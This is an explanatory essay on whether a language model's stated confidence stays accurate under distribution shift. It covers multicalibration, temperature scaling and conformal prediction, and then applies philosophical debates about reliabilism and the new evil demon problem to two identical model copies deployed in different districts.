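The model that always states 70% fails this requirement, because under A's weights the sum is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. The rival that states 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones passes for every weighting based on difficulty, because its gap is zero on both kinds of question. An operator can then estimate the rival's accuracy in a new deployment by averaging its stated confidence over the unchecked questions, which gives 86% in A and 54% in B.

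Matching averages, which Kim and colleagues note is often called "multiaccuracy", is a weaker condition than calibration. Calibration in the new deployment requires the condition to hold separately among the answers at each confidence level, which is how Wu and colleagues define multicalibration.

The MCBoost algorithm adjusts existing predictions to meet the requirement. It uses regression on checked answers to search for a weighting under which the predictions are wrong on average, then corrects them. It repeats this until it finds no substantial error. Given the 70% model and a marker for difficulty, it would move the label towards 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones.

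Kim and colleagues prove that a model adjusted in this way is "universally adaptable", meaning that in any new population, its error in estimating an average is at most that of reweighting, plus α, plus a term for how poorly the class fits the true weighting. They tested this on two American health surveys by estimating the share of people who died within 15 years. In the first survey 27.7% of adults died, compared with 17.6% in the second, whose participants differed in age and ethnicity, among other things. The table shows each estimate's error for the second survey, in percentage points.

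| Method | All adults | Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey's average, uncorrected | 10.10 | 1.57 | 4.22 |
| Reweighting | 2.37 | 0.00 | 3.53 |
| Ordinary prediction model | 1.11 | 6.03 | 0.51 |
| Multicalibrated prediction model | 0.52 | 1.76 | 2.19 |

Multicalibration reduced the ordinary model's error for adults overall and in all 12 demographic groups except people aged 75 and over. But much of the improvement over the uncorrected average came from using a prediction model, with or without multicalibration.

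In a second experiment, the results depended heavily on the class of weightings. Kim and colleagues applied increasingly extreme artificial shifts to survey data on who had voted in the 2014 midterm election. When the algorithm searched for errors with a linear method, the resulting model had low error overall. When it searched with decision trees, the model did well on shifts that came from a decision tree but made considerable errors on the others. Reweighting was nearly unbiased even under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely.

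### Extensions of the result

*HappyMap* (2023) extended the approach from estimating averages to making predictions and measuring their uncertainty. It also begins with the case where the class contains the new population's true weighting.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues went beyond covariate shift by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the input. Suppose a model is multicalibrated to within α, now measured with squared errors, for the joint weighting of every deployment being considered. They prove that no rule for correcting its stated confidence can lower its Brier score in any of those deployments by more than 2√α. If α is 0.0001, recalibration can lower the score by at most 0.02.

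Fewer models can meet this stronger requirement. A model that states the true chance of being right on every input is multicalibrated for any weighting of inputs, but it may fail when the weights depend on outcomes. The model that states 75% on both permit questions does meet the joint requirement in both districts.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, under covariate shift, multicalibration for a rich enough class brings predictions close to the best possible. The theorem's numbers are far from practical. For a model with ten confidence levels, α has to be about 4 in 100 billion to guarantee a Brier score within 0.3 of the best. A model that always states 50% is already that close, since its score is 0.25.

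*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) bounds the error in the more realistic case where the class contains only an approximation to the true weighting. The bound grows with the distance between the approximation and the true weighting. The paper also shows that the guarantee weakens for rare inputs. If a new deployment serves only one group from the test, the error bound is the tolerance α divided by that group's share of the test. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the bound is 5 points for a group that made up a tenth of the test and 50 points for one that made up a hundredth.

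In their simulations, the algorithm barely reduced errors for particular groups when it had no information about who belonged to them. Similarly, multicalibration can't correct a language model's confidence on nurses' questions if nothing in the data distinguishes them from other people's. Ye and Li suggest decision trees as a safer default when the developer knows little about the coming shift. That advice calls for some caution, because in Kim and colleagues' voting experiment the trees did worse on shifts of a different form.

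### Learning from several deployments

A developer with checked answers from several deployments can look for signs that the model's confidence will remain accurate in a new one. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 90% probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95%. The classifier may be relying on something whose meaning differs between hospitals, such as technicians' marks on X-rays. If 90% of these patients were ill in both hospitals, that would be some evidence that the classifier relies on more stable features, such as signs of infection in the lungs.

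For a simple kind of model they prove something much stronger. A classifier that is calibrated in every training hospital ignores the unstable features entirely, and so is calibrated in every other hospital too. In the version of the theorem for yes-or-no outcomes, the conditions are:

- the classifier combines its features linearly, and among the ill, as among the healthy, the features follow bell curves;
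- the illness is equally common in every hospital, and the stable features are related to it in the same way everywhere;
- there are more than twice as many training hospitals as unstable features, and they differ enough from one another;
- the classifier's calibration is exact, which no finite sample can establish.

With 50 unstable features, the theorem requires more than 100 hospitals. It also doesn't cover shifts in the base rate, which are common in medicine. Unless such conditions hold, a model calibrated in several deployments is guaranteed to be calibrated only in mixtures of them. Wald and colleagues say that the theory motivates their methods but does not fully justify them.

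The experiments are more encouraging. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 66.7%. Further training that penalised miscalibration in each training hospital separately raised this to 75.8%, though results varied widely between runs. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show that the model's confidence was calibrated in the new places.

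Yu, Bates and colleagues, in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), did measure calibration in new places. Instead of fitting one temperature to everything, their method chooses one for each input:

1. Fit a separate temperature to the checked answers from each known source.
2. Record the model's internal representation of each input, together with the temperature of the source it came from.
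3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the representation.
4. For a new input, use the predicted temperature to correct the confidence.

Yu and colleagues fitted their calibration method to microscope images of cells from four sources and tested it on images from 14 others. One network's average expected calibration error (ECE) in the new sources was 0.207 without correction, 0.118 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.051 with their method. The gains were smaller on other datasets. On photographs of landmarks, for example, the corresponding figures for another network were 0.114, 0.108 and 0.098. The researchers expect the method to work when a new source resembles the known ones or is a mixture of them.

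Roschewitz and colleagues call it "highly impractical" to assume that a developer has several sources and that those sources capture future shifts. A company whose model already runs in 40 places may meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. Their 2025 comparison of calibration methods didn't include this one, so they are criticizing its requirements, not its results.

The simplest of the methods compared performed well. For single models, the best results on changed data came from adding unrelated pictures of textures, equal to about a tenth of the checked data, to the data used for recalibration. Temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a newer method designed for changed data. Another such method, which adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an input is, helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

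The unrelated images probably help by lowering the model's confidence in general. Lower confidence is appropriate for new data on which accuracy has fallen, and it would also explain why calibration often got worse on the original data. When the researchers averaged the predictions of several models, adding unrelated images often made calibration worse even on the changed data. Recalibrating each model in the ordinary way before averaging worked better. These results are all for image classifiers and may not apply to confidence that a language model states in words.

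### Sets of answers with a promised coverage rate

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence level. The set is designed to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, called its coverage.

Suppose a developer has 99 checked multiple-choice questions. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so higher scores are worse. It takes the 90th-lowest score as a cut-off. For a new question, it scores every option in the same way and forms a set of those at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives Canberra 70%, Sydney 20%, Melbourne 7% and Perth 3%, the set is Canberra and Sydney.

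If the new question comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the score of its correct option is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model will need larger sets.

When the mix of questions shifts, test and deployment questions are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the cut-off covers 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones, which averages 90% on the developer's test. Coverage is then about 96% in deployment A and 84% in B. If only the mix of questions has changed (covariate shift), reweighting the test scores can restore 90% coverage. With B's weights, a hard question's score counts nine times as much as an easy one's, so the cut-off rises until the sets cover 90% of B's mix.

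In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt this to text, where inputs are too varied to estimate weights directly. They convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They then train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, and use its odds as the weights for the old scores. The method also reserves some weight for the possibility that the new question's score is worse than any seen so far, which makes the cut-off more cautious.

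This reserve grows as the effective sample size shrinks. If it exceeds 10% of the total weight, the only way to meet a 90% target is to list every option, from which the user learns nothing. The formula implies that this must happen once the effective sample size falls below nine.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open language models on six-option questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs in which coverage fell well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. The reweighted method raised the median coverage for every model. The sets grew modestly overall, but the method did more than enlarge them all equally, since it helped most where coverage had been lowest and changed little where coverage was already adequate.

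In theory, the method is guaranteed to reach 90% minus a shortfall that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two settings. Nobody can measure that difference without checked answers from the new deployment. The method also needs a batch of questions from the new deployment, and Lin and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions. They warn that a larger answer set does not mean the underlying model has become more reliable.

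Another approach is to use the model's own answers on the new inputs in place of checked ones. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, do this for image classifiers, adding some randomness to the labels where the classifier is uncertain. This reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. Their guarantee requires a limit on how much the images in each category have changed, and depends on how well the classifier did on the original data. A model that confidently repeats the same mistake would supply wrong labels with little sign of a problem.

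### What unchecked inputs can't show

The inputs alone can show that the mix of questions has changed. If a classifier can tell new questions from old ones better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on, the two distributions differ. That difference doesn't by itself show that the model's confidence has become less accurate. A classifier could easily separate A's questions from B's, even though the model that states 90% or 50% is calibrated on both.

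The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose a district tightens its building rules overnight. People ask the same questions about sheds as before and the model still answers "No" with 90% confidence, but that answer is now right only 60% of the time. Because the inputs and replies have the same distribution as the day before, any method that uses only these will give the same result as it did then. Reweighting the old checked answers, for example, gives each one a weight of 1, so the estimated accuracy is still 90%.

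Even when the inputs change, they may not show which correction to make. In the earlier medical example, the symptoms that led the model to state a 50% risk occurred in 16% of the hospital's patients and 11.5% of the clinic's. If the disease is rarer at the clinic but causes the same symptoms, this drop implies that 5% of the clinic's patients have it, and the risk for those with the symptoms is 17%. But the drop could also be a covariate shift, in which fewer people have the symptoms but half of those with the symptoms are ill, as at the hospital. The stated 50% would then be right. Both explanations fit the unchecked data, and collecting more of it wouldn't show which is correct.

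More detailed data can sometimes rule out a pure change in base rate, because such a change would leave the new patients a mixture of the same two groups as before. The data can't rule out covariate shift, which allows any change in the mix of inputs, or concept shift, which needn't change the inputs at all. To choose between these, the operator has to use outside knowledge, such as how patients reach the clinic or when the rules last changed, or check some answers. For the sheds, checking a random sample of 15 answers would reveal the fall from 90% to 60% nearly four times in five.

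## If two copies state the same confidence and only one is reliable, is the other at fault?

In the earlier permit example, identical copies answer the same question about sheds in two districts. Suppose both reply "No, 90% sure". That confidence is accurate in the lenient district but 30 points too high in the strict one, where "No" is right only 60% of the time. Users in the strict district can reasonably complain about the number, but it is harder to say what their copy did wrong, because the other copy did the same thing.

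Philosophers have argued about a case like this since the 1980s. They ask whether a belief is justified, meaning roughly that a person is entitled to hold it, whether or not it is true. We can apply their accounts to a language model without deciding whether it believes anything if we treat its stated confidence as the output of a process that takes text as input.

### The new evil demon problem

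Descartes asked how anyone could know that a demon isn't feeding them false experiences. The new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised in 1983 and Cohen developed in 1984, assumes that you aren't deceived and compares you with someone who is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes this person as having had the same experiences, apparent memories and habits of reasoning as you since birth. You both look at the window and believe that it is raining, but you are usually right about such things and your counterpart almost never is.

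The target is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process or ground behind it is reliable. The argument against it is short:

1. The deceived person's beliefs are as justified as yours.
2. The processes that produce the deceived person's beliefs are unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

The permit copies are a milder case, because the strict district is an ordinary place and the copy's answer there is still right more often than not. Showing that two copies are the same is also easier than showing that two people are, since an engineer can confirm that the weights, input and settings match.

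The demon argument doesn't apply directly when the copies receive inputs that a model could tell apart. Deployments A and B send their copies different questions, so a better model could state lower confidence in B. In the *Simpsons* example, Llama stated 80% confidence although its three passages named three different planets. A duplicate that received only the correct passage would have had different evidence, so it would not be Llama's counterpart in the argument. Llama's 80% was a poor response to the passages it received, however the philosophical dispute is settled.

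### Extending reliabilism to confidence

Traditional reliabilists count how many of a process's beliefs are true. A confidence of 90% is neither true nor false, so they need another measure.

In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015), Dunn measures reliability by calibration alone, using the squared gaps between stated confidence and actual frequency that make up the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. Dunn rejects the full Brier score with an example about birds. One process detects a red patch in a tree and gives 70% confidence that a cardinal is there. It is right 70% of the time, because berries are red too. Another detects a blue patch and gives 60% confidence that a blue jay is there, although a blue jay is there 95% of the time. The blue jay process has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, even though only the cardinal process's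 confidence matches how often it is right.

By this measure, the copy in the lenient district scores a perfect 0, and the copy in the strict district scores (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09.

But Dunn also counts what a process would do in nearby circumstances, because an actual record can be lucky. Suppose a professor lies to every other visitor, and a student happens to have come only on truthful turns. All the student's beliefs are true, but we wouldn't call the way she got them reliable. Dunn varies the surroundings while keeping the process and any non-accidental patterns fixed. The strict district's building rules are not accidental, so they stay fixed. But which copy serves which district may well be accidental, in which case each copy could easily have received the other's users. If both districts count equally, "No" is right 75% of the time across these circumstances, and both copies score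 (0.9 − 0.75)², or 0.0225. So the verdict depends on which circumstances count as nearby, and Dunn grants that this is a difficult question in general.

Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016), objects that calibration isn't enough. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days can announce 20% every morning without looking at the weather data. She is calibrated, but she ignores her evidence. On Tang's account, a confidence of x is justified if it meets two conditions:

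- it is based on some ground, such as an experience or a piece of testimony, and propositions believed on that ground are true at a rate of about x;
- the person has no fuller ground on which the rate would be different.

The rate is a hypothetical frequency over many similar cases, so a coin tossed only once can still have a 50% chance of landing heads.

In the permit case, each copy bases its confidence on the wording of the question and has no further information to consult. If we count only cases in each copy's own district, 90% confidence is justified for the copy in the lenient district but not for the copy in the strict one.

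Tang's second condition matters more for the model that states 70% on everything. This model is perfectly calibrated on the developer's test, so it passes Dunn's test. It fails Tang's condition if the questions themselves show which are easy, because its fuller ground would support 90% on those and 50% on the rest. Dunn discusses almost the same case, in which one method of diagnosing broken fingers uses only swelling and always gives 70%, while another also uses pain and gives 50% or 90%. If the underlying rates are stable, Dunn counts both as perfectly reliable and says the second is better in a different respect, because it is more informative.

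In *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew (2018) finds a flaw in Tang's second condition. Suppose two people know that a die is fair and, on that basis, are 50% confident that it shows an even number. Both also know that it shows 2 or 3. One learned this as a single fact, while the other learned separately that the number is below 4 and that it is above 1. "Below 4" alone would support a confidence of only one third, so by Tang's condition the second person's confidence is unjustified and the first person's is justified. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat them differently and instead assesses confidence in two ways, relative to the ground a person used and relative to the fullest ground the person has. On the developer's test, the constant 70% passes the first assessment and fails the second.

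His main objection to both Dunn and Tang is that neither explains why matching a frequency is valuable. A person's confidence could match many other quantities, such as the share of people with the same evidence who have formed an opinion on the matter. A person can also be calibrated trivially, by assigning 50% to every statement and to its negation.

On Pettigrew's accuracy-based account, a confidence is justified if no other confidence would have a noticeably better expected score, given the ground and the objective probabilities. He uses strictly proper scores, so the best confidence is always the objective probability given the ground. That is 90% in the lenient district and 60% in the strict one, where stating 90% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.09, which is also the copy's score on Dunn's measure. Pettigrew concludes that the same confidences are justified on all three accounts,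 which differ only in their reasons. If the probabilities come from the strict district, the copy's 90% there is unjustified on all three.

### The internalist verdict

Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker. If we treat a copy's internal state as the equivalent, both copies are equally justified. Cohen defends this verdict by arguing that a thinker whose belief suits the available evidence is not responsible "for circumstances beyond his ken". Others connect justification with duty or rationality, and point out that the deceived person reasons as carefully as anyone else.

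The permit case supports this verdict more than the demon case does. Both copies received the same words, so the strict copy could have stated a more accurate number only if its duplicate had stated a less accurate one. "At fault" normally implies that a better option was available, and here both copies had the same options.

But two copies can be equally justified without being well justified, as when both state 99% on every question. Internalists still need to explain which confidence fits which evidence, and Tang cites the philosopher Juan Comesaña's objection that they may be unable to do this without circularity. It is circular to say that 90% fits the shed question because one ought to be 90% confident. Internalists could instead say that it fits because "No" is usually right about 90% of the time, but that explanation relies on the frequencies they meant to exclude.

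### How reliabilists reply

In *Should Reliabilists Be Worried About Demon Worlds?*, Lyons (2012) accepts most of the difference between you and the deceived person. He argues that some of the victim's beliefs are justified even in the demon's world, and that others are unjustified but have some positive status. The remaining beliefs are mainly perceptual, and he argues that on reflection these don't seem justified. On this view, the strict copy's 90% in the permit case would be unjustified.

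Reliabilists can answer the objection that this is harsh on a thinker who made no mistake in reasoning by separating wrongness from blame. We excuse people who break a rule because of facts they couldn't have known, but they still broke it. The reliabilist Alvin Goldman drew a similar line in 1988 between strong justification, which requires reliability, and weak justification, which requires only blamelessness in someone whose process is unreliable. Laurence BonJour replied that this misses the intuition that the victim is no less justified than we are. A looser definition, on which any blameless belief is weakly justified, would put the victim and us in the same class, but it would also include brainwashed people. A model trained on forged building codes would be blameless in that sense, but its 90% confidence would still be worse than the strict copy's.

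Another reply is to judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions. Goldman's 1986 version defines normal worlds as those where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. Perception works in such worlds, so the demon's victim is justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that, on this view, clairvoyance could never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked, because it doesn't work in normal worlds. It also records the objection that the view would make our general beliefs about the world justified almost by definition. Later versions instead use the conditions that are normal for a thinker's own faculties. Faria (2017) prefers normal-conditions reliabilism to its indexical rival, described below, and argues that it can meet recent objections.

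For a language model, normal conditions might be those of the developer's test. If the test resembled the lenient district, both permit copies are justified. But a model that states 60% on the shed question, which is exactly right in the strict district, would be unjustified there because 60% is too low under normal conditions. This is the clairvoyance problem again. A developer could also make its model's confidence justified by choosing a favourable test. For people, normal conditions can be taken to be those in which their faculties developed, but a general-purpose model has no equally clear set of normal conditions.

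Comesaña's indexical reliabilism (2002) holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it is actually reliable, where "actually", like "here", changes its reference depending on who is speaking. Ask Zaar (2024), in *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism*, describes the view as combining two readings of "actually", which picks out either the speaker's world or one fixed actual world. We can call the demon's victim justified, meaning that perception is reliable in our world, or unjustified, meaning that it is unreliable in the victim's.

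The view concerns possible worlds, but we can adapt it to districts. An assessor in the lenient district could say that both copies' confidence is justified, because 90% is accurate where the assessor lives. An assessor in the strict district could say that neither copy's is. They would not be contradicting each other, just as two people on the telephone don't when one says "it is raining here" and the other says "it is dry here." This explains why we are drawn to both verdicts, but it doesn't help a user in the strict district to learn that the copy counts as justified when someone elsewhere describes it. Ask Zaar objects that the view needs a linguistic mechanism to explain how "actually reliable" shifts between its readings. Without one, the view may amount to the simpler claim that we have two concepts of justification.

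In *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, Baysan (2017) argues that reliabilists need none of these alterations. One defence of that position treats reliability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, so perhaps a process stays reliable where a demon prevents it from succeeding. Madison (2021) criticises this defence in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*. The defence is also hard to apply to the permit case. Both districts are ordinary places with ordinary rules, so there is no reason to think that success in the lenient one shows the model's true disposition while failure in the strict one is due to interference.

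### Which success rate?

The dispute so far has repeatedly depended on which cases to count. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and statisticians call it the reference-class problem. Tang illustrates it with Ida, a pupil who is 90% confident that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. The process behind her confidence could be described as believing a human being, believing a teacher, believing this teacher about Darwin, or believing this teacher when he speaks in a low voice, and each description has its own success rate.

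The differences can be large. In the running example, suppose a user in deployment B asks an easy question and receives an answer labelled 70% confident.

| Answers counted | Share correct | Error of the 70% label |
|---|---|---|
| This model on the developer's test | 70% | none |
| This model in deployment B | 54% | 16 points too high |
| This model on easy questions | 90% | 20 points too low |
| This one answer | 100% or 0% | 30 points too low or 70 too high |

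Each row describes the same answer correctly. Narrowing the description doesn't solve the problem, because every confidence between 0% and 100% is wrong under the narrowest one. Tang faces a similar problem with one-off events such as Darwin's birth, and responds by counting the beliefs Ida formed in the same way about other claims.

William Alston's solution, which Tang adopts in outline, defines the process by the psychological mechanism that produced Ida's confidence. That mechanism responds to some features of the situation and ignores others. If it would have produced 90% confidence whatever the teacher's voice, the voice doesn't belong in the description of the process. Comesaña's similar solution, which Pettigrew adopts, defines the process by what the belief is based on. Any theory of justification has to specify that basis anyway.

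These proposals may be easier to apply to a language model than to a person. Alston has to assume that a definite mechanism produces each belief, while an engineer can change one feature of a prompt and see whether the stated confidence changes. For the model that always states 70%, nothing in the question affects the stated confidence, so the relevant class is all the questions it receives.

But Madison separates three things a reliabilist has to specify: which process, over what period, and in which worlds. Alston and Comesaña address the first, which is settled here because the permit copies have the same mechanism and the same ground. The copies differ only in where they run. Pettigrew's result that the accounts coincide doesn't help either, because the objective probability each account uses also depends on where one counts.

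### Telling a copy about its record

An operator can give the copies different inputs by adding a line to the strict copy's instructions: "In this district, your answers at 90% are right 60% of the time." The strict copy can then change its stated confidence. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield, 2015) examines whether it should simply adopt 60%.

Her main example is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that lack of oxygen at her altitude impairs reasoning, and that pilots who do such calculations there are right only half the time. Many people think her confidence should fall to 50%, even if her calculation was correct. Calibrationism generalises this judgment into the rule that your confidence should equal your expected reliability, estimated without relying on the reasoning in question. Without that restriction, the pilot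 could argue that she has enough fuel, that she concluded as much, and that this must therefore be one of the times when she got it right.

Schoenfield asks what the pilot should be 50% confident *in*. The answer matters when the pilot's reliability is 60%, because she could assign 60% either to her own conclusion or to whichever conclusion her evidence really supports.

Being rational becomes too easy if a person's track record determines how confident she should be in her own conclusion. Suppose someone with an excellent record in reasoning about coins sees 100 heads in a row and concludes that tails is due. Her record would make it rational to be highly confident in tails. Recalibration treats a language model the same way. In deployment B, it replaces 70% with 54% regardless of the reasoning behind each answer. This corrects the average confidence but doesn't make fallacious reasoning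 sound.

Applying a correction for unreliability to what the evidence supports, instead of to what you concluded, can give absurd results. Suppose you are 80% confident that your child will win a dance competition, then learn that you always overrate your children's chances by 20 points. You infer that your evidence supports 60%. Under this rule, you would then subtract another 20 points and adopt 40%. The rule also departs from how we treat instruments. If a thermometer is right half the time, we put 50% on its reading, not on whatever the temperature really is.

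Schoenfield suggests keeping the first version as advice about reasoning but not as a standard for rational belief. On that view, the strict copy does well to lower its stated confidence to 60% when the operator reports its track record, even if it originally answered the question badly.

### Combining reliability with Bayesian updating

Bayesians require a person's degrees of confidence to obey the laws of probability and to change by a fixed rule, called conditionalization, when new evidence arrives. They have trouble saying where the starting values should come from, because even someone who begins certain that the moon is made of cheese can obey all the laws of probability.

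In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), Beddor proposes that starting values are justified only if they are accurate enough, on average, across relevantly similar situations. He applies the same test to ways of revising them. Suppose it is raining in half of the relevant situations, and how things look through the window is right 90% of the time. The most reliable policy is to start with 50% confidence in rain and move to 90% when it looks rainy, as conditionalization requires. Beddor proves more generally that conditionalizing is the most reliable way to revise for someone who starts with the most reliable values, provided that the evidence is true and the person can tell what it is.

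The proof covers only policies that give the same result whenever someone learns the same thing. That restriction fits the permit copies exactly. The most reliable confidence is 75% for both copies if the relevant situations include both districts equally, but 90% for one and 60% for the other if only each copy's own district counts. Beddor doesn't choose between these. He discusses the demon's victim and lists the appeals to normal conditions and to excuses, but leaves the problem open.

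Beddor conjectures that the threshold for "accurate enough" is the best score the thinker can achieve. Tang had already objected to tying justification to ability in this way. Someone who can't follow a simple logical inference may be doing her best, but that doesn't seem to make her confidence fully justified. By Beddor's threshold, a small model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones might be as justified in always stating 70% as a better model is in stating 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones.

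The combined theory handles self-testing better. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne looks at her fuel gauge every day, believes whatever it shows, and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After a week she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Beddor says that her only evidence was the readings, and that readings alone wouldn't raise a Bayesian's confidence in the gauge beyond what they already supported. An operator who had a third copy of the model mark the strict copy's permit answers would make the same mistake, because the third copy would mark "no permit needed" correct for the same reason that the strict copy gave that answer.

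### Trusting an algorithm

While the accounts above assess the thinker, computational reliabilism assesses the person who relies on a computer's output. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced the view in 2018 and first applied it to scientific simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process and there are ways to gather evidence that it is. One can check the program against its specification and the world, test whether its results hold under small changes in the assumptions, examine its past successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge. Durán and others have since applied the view to medical AI.

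This suits stated confidence well, because a user in the strict district mainly wants to know whether to act on the 90%. It also allows users' justification to differ between districts even if we make no judgment about the copies. But the generality problem returns when a user has to decide which evidence is relevant. Although a long record of success in the lenient district is a record of the same model, it would mislead a user in the strict one. This problem can be serious, as with the Wang model, whose average error changed direction from one large study to the next.

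### Two questions about one number

The dispute may conflate two questions. Internalists would be answering the question of whether the copy responded well to its input, and reliabilists the question of whether its stated confidence can be relied on where the copy runs.

A model can respond well to its input without stating a reliable number, and the reverse is also possible. The permit copies responded equally well, but only one copy's number is reliable. The model that always states 70% responds poorly because it ignores visible differences in difficulty, but its number is right on average on the developer's test. An assessment that used a single word for both qualities would misdescribe one of these cases.

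Goldman objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, by Comesaña and Ernest Sosa, that ordinary people don't use two notions of justification, each tied to different circumstances. That is a fair objection to a theory of what "justified" means, but it has less force here because the current proposal doesn't need the word. People already distinguish a well-made map from one that is still accurate, without having to decide which quality makes a map "justified".

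The first question may turn into the second. The input is only a few words, so it is hard to explain why 90% is or isn't a good response to the shed question without considering how often "No" is right for people who type those words. If nine tenths of them live in the lenient district, "No" is right 87% of the time, and the copies' 90% is a good response. If half do, "No" is right 75% of the time, and 90% is too high. Both questions are then about reliability, but the first counts everyone who might have sent the input, while the second counts only those who send it here.

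The distinction still holds in a weaker form despite this objection. We can recognize some poor responses without counting anything, such as when a model gives 90% to a statement and 30% to its negation. More importantly, the answer to the first question must be the same for both permit copies, whichever users we count. If 90% was too high for the words they received, it was also too high in the lenient district, where it happened to be accurate. The copy in the strict district is therefore no more at fault than the other copy.

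The two copies may well share a fault, since either could have asked where the user lived. The operator in the strict district, unlike either copy, could have supplied the answer.
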